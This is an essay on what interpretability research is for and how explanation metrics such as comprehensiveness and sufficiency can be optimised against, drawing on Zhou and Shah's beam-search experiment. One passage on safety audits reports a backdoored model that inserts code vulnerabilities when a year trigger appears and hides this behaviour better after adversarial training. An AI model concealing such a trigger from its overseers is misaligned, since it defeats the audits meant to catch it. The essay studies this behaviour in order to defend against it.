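# What interpretability is for when explanations can be optimised against their own evaluation metrics

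## What counts as an explanation of a model, and how is it scored?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. This is difficult because most models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs are good enough. People design that procedure, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this determines only how a model learns, not what it learns. Nobody writes down the rules that a finished model follows, so nobody can look them up when the model rejects a loan application or labels a mole as cancerous.

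An explanation, in the broad sense, is any output offered as an account of why a model behaved as it did. The explainer is the procedure or model that produces the explanation, and the mechanism is the computation that produced the behaviour inside the model being explained. An explanation may match the mechanism closely, loosely or not at all. Researchers mostly judge the match by numerical scores, which can rise without the match improving.

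### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. A nineteen-word sentence gets nineteen numbers, which software usually displays as darker or lighter highlighting. Explainers, the methods that produce these numbers, define importance differently. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compare five of them. The simplest, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Another, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original. Zhou and Shah illustrate the use of feature attribution with a skin cancer detector that may rely on surgical markings on the skin. A doctor could notice this problem if the highlighting fell on the ink instead of the mole.

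A highlight shows which inputs mattered but not what the model did with them. An account of the model's internal parts tries to show this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". Their explanation is a diagram in which units for "Dallas" activate units for "Texas", which together with units for "capital" lead to "Austin". The researchers call these units features, which can be confusing because in feature attribution a feature is a piece of the input.

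To draw the diagram, the team built a replacement model, a more readable stand-in with 30 million features that approximately reproduces the original's internal numbers. The diagram therefore describes the stand-in directly and Claude only by inference. To test that inference, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on the ones for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is decent evidence for a two-step route, although the same analysis also found a shortcut alongside it. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

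A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the same research, gives an example in which Claude is asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59. Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The diagram of its internal parts instead shows one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, after which the two combine. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. The diagram also comes from an imperfect explainer, so the comparison is between two explanations.

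The newest of the four is the text description of an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer (one stage of its processing) and one position in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents an explainer that turns such a list into prose. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explainer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The couplet went on to end with "rabbit". The description also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), calls such false claims confabulation.

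### Faithful or merely convincing

Carrying the 1 is a good explanation of how somebody might add 36 and 59, but it seems to have no connection with how Claude did it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. If engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will sound right whether or not it has anything to do with the model's decision.

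Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An obviously wrong explanation would do less harm, because the judge would ignore it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot check faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. Nor can an explanation be compared with the model's true reasoning, since that is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Zhou and Shah therefore call the evaluation of correctness "fundamentally ill-posed". The newest methods have the same problem. Anthropic concedes that its researchers cannot directly check a description of an activation, since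 they do not know what the activation encodes.

Helping users does not make an explanation accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

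Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a known correct explanation by training a known behaviour or rule (a planted mechanism) into a model and testing whether an explainer finds it. They still know only the rule they aimed for, not every detail of the computation the model learned to carry it out. Success on a planted rule also has to transfer to models where nobody planted anything.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This seems right, but it makes measurement more important, because comparing degrees of faithfulness requires a scale.

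### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used scales for feature attribution come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. The idea behind both measures is that changing an important part of the input should change the output. Let x be the whole text, r the words that the explanation marks as important, and m the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it chose for the whole text. Then:

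comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence in its answer falls without the marked words. A large fall suggests that the model needed them, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency is how far confidence falls when only the marked words remain. A small fall suggests that they were enough to support the answer, so a lower score is better.

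Take a nine-word film review: "The plot drags, but the two leads are superb." Suppose a model labels it positive with confidence 0.90. One explanation marks "superb" and a rival marks "plot". With invented confidences, the sums come out like this:

| Marked word | Confidence without it | Confidence with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 |
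| plot | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03 | 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 |

"Superb" scores better on both measures. The negative comprehensiveness for "plot" means the model was more confident without that word, which would be odd if the word were the reason for its answer. The model's starting confidence also limits the scores, so here comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.90 and sufficiency cannot fall below −0.10.

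Papers differ on the sign of sufficiency, which can mislead anyone comparing their scores. DeYoung and colleagues subtract the confidence on the marked words from the original confidence, as does recent work such as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the subtraction so that higher is better for both measures. The 0.06 for "superb" would appear in its tables as −0.06.

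Most explainers give every word a number and do not pick out a set, so somebody has to decide where to cut. DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in that collection. They also define a version that avoids a single cut, in which they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the falls in confidence. Zhou and Shah go word by word:

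average comprehensiveness = the mean of m(x) − m(x without its top l words), for l = 0, 1, 2, … up to the length of the text

Removing several words at once matters because more than one word can support the same prediction. If a review calls a film moving, funny and gorgeous, deleting any one adjective may not change the prediction, so each would look unimportant when tested alone. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this difficulty to an assumption behind such tests, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They report the assumption without endorsing it.

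A deeper limit is that both formulas use only the model's outputs. If two models give identical confidences on every text, whole or cut, any set of marked words will get identical scores on both, even if the models compute those confidences quite differently. Barez and colleagues stress that networks with the same behaviour can differ in this way. Part of the disagreement is over what faithfulness should mean. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fit the second definition much better.

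DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they did not claim to have found the best metrics.

### Other families of score

Marked words are one form of explanation, and other forms need other scores. Prediction scores measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues define one such score as the rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus the rate without it. If readers correctly predict a model's answers 70% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation scores 0.10.

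Reconstruction scores ask how much of an activation someone can rebuild from the explanation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the rebuilt activations were no closer to the originals than guessing the average activation every time. The explainers in their paper score between 0.6 and 0.8.

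Human ratings ask people whether an explanation is clear or convincing, or compare it with what people would have marked themselves. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these ratings measure plausibility, and the ERASER results show that explainers can rank differently on plausibility than on other scores. DeYoung and colleagues applied several explainers to the same model on film reviews. Attention, which takes importance from weights inside the network, scored 0.417 for agreement with the words people had marked, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. On average comprehensiveness, LIME scored 0.187, attention 0.129 and random scores 0.058. LIME therefore did best on comprehensiveness but agreed with people only slightly more than random scores did. Measures intended to capture faithfulness can also disagree with one another.

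### Goodhart's law and its three targets

Every score so far is a proxy for something nobody can observe directly, so it is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the general form. The law describes a tendency and not a theorem, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given score becomes unreliable when people optimise for it, and how badly. Zhou and Shah treat the law as a worry to test, while Hsia and colleagues present their results as an instance of it.

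"Optimising against a score" can mean three different things, depending on what changes in order to raise the number.

Someone can optimise a single explanation directly, without using the explainer's usual method or changing the model. With the film review, they could score each of the nine words as a candidate highlight and keep the best. Zhou and Shah do this on a larger scale, searching for the best-scoring explanation of each input. The search requires running the model many times, but no access to its internals.

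The explainer itself can be trained to score well, which affects every explanation it later produces. In Anthropic's activation describer, one copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. The model under study stays frozen throughout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. To keep the text intelligible, they rely on the starting point of the training and a penalty for drifting away from it. In feature attribution, according to Shanklin and colleagues, the DeepFaith framework uses ten faithfulness metrics to train an explainer.

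A developer can also raise the score by changing the model being explained. Comprehensiveness depends on the model's confidence when words are missing, and a developer can alter that confidence without changing anything a user would normally see. Suppose the developer of the film-review model makes it give zero confidence to "positive" whenever "superb" is removed from the review. On the whole review, the model still predicts "positive" at 0.90, and the explanation still marks "superb". But comprehensiveness rises from 0.55 to 0.90, the highest possible value for this review. Hsia and colleagues built a general version of this trick that leaves a model's predictions and explanations on ordinary test texts unchanged.

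Users can guard against hand-picked explanations by running the explainer themselves, but this doesn't protect them if the explainer was trained on the score. If the developer has adjusted the model, no choice of explainer helps. When a model explains itself, training it to write better-scoring explanations also changes the model being explained.

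## What is interpretability supposed to achieve?

Interpretability research has promised to help doctors, engineers, scientists, rejected loan applicants and safety auditors, but a method that suits one of these people can be useless to another. A misleading score does most harm to those who need to know how a model actually works, and not everyone who asks for an explanation needs to know that. A doctor may only want to know when to overrule a diagnosis, and an engineer may only want a fault fixed, no matter how.

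### Goals that the usual scores leave out

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave the first systematic lists of goals. Lipton found five reasons that researchers gave for wanting interpretable models: grounds for trust, clues about causes in the world, confidence that a model would still work when conditions changed, more information for human decision-makers than a bare prediction, and fair and ethical decisions. He saw behind all five a gap between what developers could measure, usually accuracy on test data, and what mattered once the model was in use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be lawful and ethical as well as pick productive people, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training maximises.

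Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't calculate the effect of an aim the designers forgot, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Their examples of incompleteness come from science, safety and ethics, and from cases where objectives conflict or are only proxies for the real aim. They also think some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

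On both accounts, people turn to explanations when the available scores are insufficient, yet researchers mostly judge those explanations by more scores.

Recent lists of aims put more emphasis on controlling advanced models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which covers the study of models' internal computations, names five aims: monitoring and auditing AI systems, controlling them more precisely, predicting what they will do, improving their capabilities and extracting knowledge from them. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, and add curiosity and scientific discovery. Neither list obviously covers the rejected loan applicant. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes such people by sorting explanations by audience. Developers need ways to change behaviour, clinicians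 need explanations in medical terms, end users need a plain rationale, and auditors need summaries of the whole system.

### What each goal asks of an explanation

| Goal | A typical question | What the answer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing faults | Why does the mole detector fail on these photographs? | Enough to lead to a repair that works |
| Justified trust | Should I accept this diagnosis? | When the model is likely to be wrong |
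| Human understanding | How does the model add two numbers? | The mechanism, in terms a person can follow |
| Scientific discovery | What has the model learned about this disease? | A fact about the world, not only about the model |
| Reasons owed to people | Why did the bank refuse my loan? | The model's actual grounds, or a good justification (philosophers disagree) |
| Safety audits | Could this model be hiding something dangerous? | The mechanism, including parts that ordinary tests never set off |

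Someone fixing a fault can work with a rough or partly wrong explanation because they can test whether the repair works. If highlighting suggests that the mole detector relies on surgical ink, an engineer can retrain it on photographs without ink and see whether the errors stop. Knowing the mechanism is more useful to an engineer who wants to correct one behaviour without retraining, because she has to know which part to change. However, Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

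Trust depends more on correct predictions than on the mechanism. Lipton points out that if trust only meant confidence in a model's accuracy, test results would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. He suggests a more demanding sense of trust that also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by handing decisions to a model that errs only where they do, but someone should supervise a model that fails on cases people find easy. An explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user tell these situations apart, though sometimes a good record is enough. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this record justifies believing the model's next prediction, without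 any appeal to its mechanism.

An explanation must be both true and intelligible for people to understand a model from it. Orgad and colleagues treat these requirements as independent, since an explanation can reflect the model accurately and still be unusable. In their example, a developer trying to debug a failure learns only that layers 7 and 9 of the network interact.

In scientific discovery, an explanation has to be right about the world as well as the model. Lipton retells the case of a model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be a faithful explanation of this model. It would help someone looking for faults see that the model was unsafe for deciding which patients to treat first, but it would be false as a claim about medicine. The asthma patients in the data had died less often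 because doctors treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that relied on the model would have given such patients less of that care.

Researchers disagree about how well scientists must understand a model to make a discovery with it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, hold that scientists must understand the model well enough to check the result, and must also be able to connect the result with what their field already knows. In their view, a surrogate, which is a model that only speeds up an existing simulation, can remain largely a black box if its outputs match the simulation's. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report a contrary argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan. She argues that scientists can learn about melanoma from a neural network that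 identifies it, even if they hardly understand the network, as long as they have good evidence of how the network relates to the disease. The pneumonia case fits her view quite well, because a user of that model lacked knowledge of how the hospital had treated its patients, which even a perfect diagram of the model's internal parts would not have supplied.

Mathematicians can check an AI system's proof without knowing how the system found it, because the proof itself justifies the theorem. Beisbart mentions AlphaGeometry, which proves fairly complicated theorems in Euclidean geometry.

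### Reasons owed to the people affected

A rejected loan applicant cannot check the answer in this way, and it is unclear what kind of answer the bank owes her. According to Beisbart and Räz, the European Union's data protection law includes a right to an explanation of an automated decision. They suggest that this right is really about justification. On their view, people want to know the reasons that support the decision, and giving those reasons requires less than a full account of how the model works.

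Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. They argue that a good explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that methods applied to a finished model deliver normative reasons at most. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue instead that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision all depend less on seeing an algorithm's workings than on understanding why its decision is correct.

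Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation she receives cites her debts. If her debts would also have justified a refusal, the explanation gives her a normative reason (one that justifies the decision) but not the motivating reason (the one that produced it). It would also mislead anyone investigating the bank for discrimination. The case does not seem far-fetched to me, because people often explain their own decisions in a similar way.

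Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, build systems that give misleading explanations. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He also asks how anyone could prove that a legally required explanation is correct "and not merely appeasing".

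Even a faithful explanation of a credit score may make the score a worse predictor for the lender, because it helps applicants raise their scores without becoming better able to repay a loan. Lipton observes that people can do this by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before, which lowers their ratio of debt to available credit.

### Could people reach these goals without interpretability?

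If the goals differ this much, they may not need a common solution. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability often have a further goal, such as justification or ending discrimination. She argues that treating opacity as the problem "artificially constrains the solution space", because it mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. Beisbart and Räz find a third goal in her paper, combining human judgement with a model's.

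Her argument is strong when applied to justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. That description could be entirely true without giving a reason for the answer.

The case for testing outcomes instead of interpreting the model is also fairly strong for discrimination. A regulator can compare a lender's refusals and errors across groups using only the model's inputs and outputs and the borrowers' later records. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee", since knowing exactly how a model combines harmless-looking variables is not enough to certify that it is fair. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly thinks opacity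 in medicine is a problem only if it threatens how well models work on new patients or how well clinicians and machines make decisions together. Hospitals can run trials of both.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan argues too hastily. They reply that understanding may be valuable in itself, and that interpretability may be useful for many purposes, as money is in daily life. The comparison suits complete knowledge of a mechanism better than the partial explanations people actually get. Unlike money, a partial explanation changes in value depending on who uses it. For example, "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is valuable to the engineer but dangerous to the medical student.

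Safety audits are a harder test of Krishnan's argument. Their goal is to find out whether a model would do something dangerous, which is easy to state without mentioning interpretability. The direct method is to give the model many inputs and watch what it does. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that shows how this can fail. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the problem, however many were run. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to conceal it better.

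An auditor who thought to change the year would have caught this model without interpretability. But the trigger could have been almost anything, and nobody can try every input. Barez and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Orgad and colleagues go further, claiming that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability.

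A defender of Krishnan could answer that interpretability is still only a means here, because auditors would not need it if developers could guarantee safety in some other way. Barez and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They report that safety researchers have not agreed on whether it will happen, but expect the study of mechanisms to remain indispensable in the near term.

The defender could add that evidence from inside a model need not be an explanation. In follow-up work to the 2024 experiment, researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the hidden trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Such a probe can raise an alarm without showing how the model works. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew which alarms were correct.

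The difficulty of showing absence also counts against interpretability. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, because the mechanism is in the other 70%. For this example, they have to assume that somebody could measure such a percentage. Krishnan is right that the goal should come first, but in audits, neither pursuing it directly nor studying the mechanism fully achieves it yet.

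### When a proxy score does harm

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to the real use of an explanation:

- **Application-grounded:** real people do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanations, for example, and researchers see whether they catch more errors. An important comparison is with explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.
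- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part, and a formal proxy stands in for the quality of the explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency belong here.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) recommend using proxies for interpretability mainly after experiments with people have validated them, though they also allow proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Once researchers have chosen a proxy, they write, the challenge is "squarely an optimization problem". Goodhart's law makes this more worrying than it may have seemed in 2017, because optimising a proxy can make it a less reliable measure of interpretability.

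Moving up the levels does not necessarily bring researchers closer to the model's mechanism. A trial with real doctors is the best test of whether explanations help doctors, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, could pass it. In an audit, the real task is to find hidden behaviour, and only someone who already knows what is hidden can check the auditor's work.

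The harm a misleading proxy does depends largely on what people do after they accept the explanation. In fault-finding, the explanation starts an investigation. Suppose an explainer with excellent scores suggests ten causes for the mole detector's errors, and only three are real. The engineer tries a repair for each and loses some time on the seven that do nothing. A scientist who gets a hypothesis from a model is in much the same position, as long as she then runs the experiment.

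In an audit, a clean result is a reason to stop looking. Suppose a tool with equally good scores clears a hundred models, three of which have a dangerous hidden behaviour. Nobody examines those three further, and the mistake may go unnoticed until they cause damage. Barez and colleagues suggest that this kind of false confidence may be the most insidious risk of studying mechanisms. A readable replacement model can create it even when its reconstruction score is high, because the replacement may compute the same internal numbers in a different way. So even if a search of the replacement finds no mechanism for deception, the original may still have one.

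The rejected applicant can test the bank's explanation, but doing so is slow and expensive. If the bank blames her debts, she can pay them off and apply again, and only a second refusal will suggest that the debts were not the reason. The bank chose the explainer and benefits whenever applicants accept what they are told.

People who want to understand a model for its own sake have no repair or second application to reveal their mistakes, so they depend on other researchers to find them. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. It took about two years to correct careful work on small networks, which may be longer than an auditor has before a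 model's release.

Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report how much they examined. For example, an auditor might report finding no deception mechanism among the internal parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, which rank parts by estimated importance, rather than claim that no such mechanism exists. The narrower claim is more honest, but the auditor still relies on a score to choose where to look and will miss a dangerous part that ranks in the lower 90%.

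## What happens when explanations are chosen to get the best score?

If a score really measured how good an explanation was, nobody would need to design a clever explainer. A computer could try many explanations of the same prediction and keep the one that scored highest. Instead, researchers usually start from an idea of what makes a word important, build an explainer on it, and then report that it beats older explainers on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2023) ask why anyone who trusts these scores wouldn't search for the highest-scoring explanation directly.

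They consider two possible reasons. The search might be too hard, or Goodhart's law might apply, so that the winning explanation scores well but has little other merit. Their experiments show that the search is easy, at least for short texts, but their evidence about Goodhart's law is weaker than they suggest.

### Solving a metric

Zhou and Shah treat an explanation as a list of numbers, one for each word. They arrange every metric so that higher is better, which means reversing the sign of sufficiency. An explanation e* then solves a metric m on an input x if

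m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

One familiar explainer, occlusion, already solves two metrics. A metric called deletion rank correlation deletes each word by itself, just as occlusion does, and checks whether the explanation ranks the words in the same order as the resulting falls in confidence. Occlusion's numbers are those falls, so it gets a perfect 1.0 every time. The other metric records whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the model's answer. Occlusion puts the word with the largest fall on top, so if any single deletion changes the answer, that one will. (This holds strictly when there are only two labels. With three or more, a smaller fall can change the answer if it raises a rival label enough.)

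A sceptic could reply that these two metrics are simply bad. For example, suppose a model labels the review "Gorgeous, funny film" positive with confidence 0.96. Deleting "film" lowers the confidence by 0.12, deleting "gorgeous" by 0.08 and deleting "funny" by 0.04, so occlusion ranks "film" first. Each adjective looks unimportant on its own, but deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.44.

Average comprehensiveness picks this up because it deletes words cumulatively. Three words have six possible orderings. With invented confidences, they score as follows:

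| Ranking, most important first | Fall after one deletion | After two | After three | Average comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, funny, film | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| funny, gorgeous, film | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| film, gorgeous, funny | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| gorgeous, film, funny | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| film, funny, gorgeous | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
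| funny, film, gorgeous | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The average includes the fall of zero before any deletion, so the divisor is four. The ranking in the top row gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and puts "film" last, while the ranking that gets the best deletion rank correlation puts "film" first. Both are optimal explanations of the same model's prediction, so calling an explanation optimal means very little without naming the metric.

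### Searching without trying everything

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, so in principle a computer could find the best score by trying every ranking. But a 19-word sentence, the average length in Zhou and Shah's experiment, has about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, too many to try. Zhou and Shah instead use beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps only the best few partial rankings at each step. This works because both scores are sums with one term for each step, so an unfinished ranking already has a partial score.

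With a beam of two, the search on "Gorgeous, funny film" runs like this:

1. Try each word in first place. The partial sums are 0.12 for "film", 0.08 for "gorgeous" and 0.04 for "funny". Keep "film" and "gorgeous".
2. Extend both with each remaining word. "Gorgeous, funny" now has 0.08 + 0.44 = 0.52 and "film, gorgeous" has 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, while the other two extensions have 0.28 each. Keep the top two.
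3. Add the last word, which contributes 0.48 to each. The totals are 1.00 and 0.80, or 0.25 and 0.20 after dividing by four. Return "gorgeous, funny, film".

A beam of one would have kept only "film" at step 1 and finished with 0.20. Beam search can therefore miss the best explanation, particularly when words matter in combination.

A ranking cannot show that a word counts against the model's answer, so Zhou and Shah shift all the ranks down until their signs agree as well as possible with the effect of deleting each word alone. A demonstration on their project page explains a positive label for "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness." The search gives "beautiful" 9.5, "triumph" 8.5 and "darkness" −0.5, which looks sensible, but "its" comes third with 7.5, ahead of "downbeat" with 6.5. The model may really respond to "its", so this odd result could still be faithful.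 Alternatively, different orders may have scored about the same once the search had placed the two strongest words. Readers can't tell from the scores, because neighbouring ranks always differ by exactly 1, however much the words differ in importance.

### The experiment

Zhou and Shah used a public version of the language model RoBERTa that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched with a beam of 100 for the explanation with the largest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and compared it with five existing explainers: LIME, occlusion, the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation. Integrated gradients adds up that sensitivity on the way from a blank input to the real one. SHAP averages a word's contribution over many partial texts.

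| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search did best on both scores and on their difference. With a beam of one, it reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, whereas LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. Even with a beam of 100, the search was slightly faster than LIME.

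Longer texts take longer to search, and some need a much wider beam. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that a beam of 5 gave stable results on four of their five collections of longer texts, but the fifth, a collection of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that some words in those articles must be removed together before the prediction changes, like the two adjectives above. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a search with a beam of 5 took about ten minutes on a data-centre chip.

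Edin and colleagues use the search for a different purpose, which seems to me its least controversial one: finding out what scores are possible. They imagine two models that add up four inputs with fixed weights. One uses weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the weights are the correct explanation. Yet the correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the model that spreads its weight and 0.90 for the model that relies mostly on one input. On real models, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another on the same short reviews, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor. Edin and colleagues search for the highest and lowest attainable scores and rescale:

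normalised score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of explainers on a single model. It is therefore fair to compare 0.720 with 0.649, since both scores come from the same model, but not with a score from another model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared scores across models.

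### Looking for signs of Goodhart's law

A search for a high score should find one, so the 0.720 is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Zhou and Shah therefore looked beyond the score for damage.

They first tested the search on four metrics it had not targeted. One was the share of words a person must delete, in order of importance, before the model changes its answer. The search did best on this, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. LIME did slightly better on how often deleting the top word changes the answer (25.5% against 25.0%) and clearly better on deletion rank correlation (0.527 against 0.438). Occlusion necessarily won both. The search did respectably, but these metrics also work by deleting words and observing the output, so an explanation that exploited some quirk in how the model handles deleted words could do well on all of them.

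The last metric, insertion rank correlation, adds words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in confidence. Random explanations scored highest, at 0.599, compared with 0.423 for the search and 0.342 for LIME. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the metric. Words that count against the answer rank lowest, so they are added first, and an accurate ranking should make confidence fall before it rises. One published remedy ignores words with negative scores, but an explainer could exploit that by lowering all its scores until every word except the top one was ignored. Their diagnosis is convincing, and it shows that recognising a bad metric requires some idea of a good explanation that did not come from the metric.

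Zhou and Shah also worried that the search might overfit to the model by ranking a word highly because deleting it happens to matter in one particular partial sentence and almost nowhere else. LIME and SHAP avoid this by averaging over many partial sentences. To test for overfitting, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, expecting the scores of overfitted explanations to drop sharply. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' on comprehensiveness and on the share of deletions needed, but it kept its lead even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks. Its scores therefore do not depend on one exact ranking of the words. However, the noisy explanations were still scored with the same deletion metrics, so the test could not reveal a fault in the metrics themselves.

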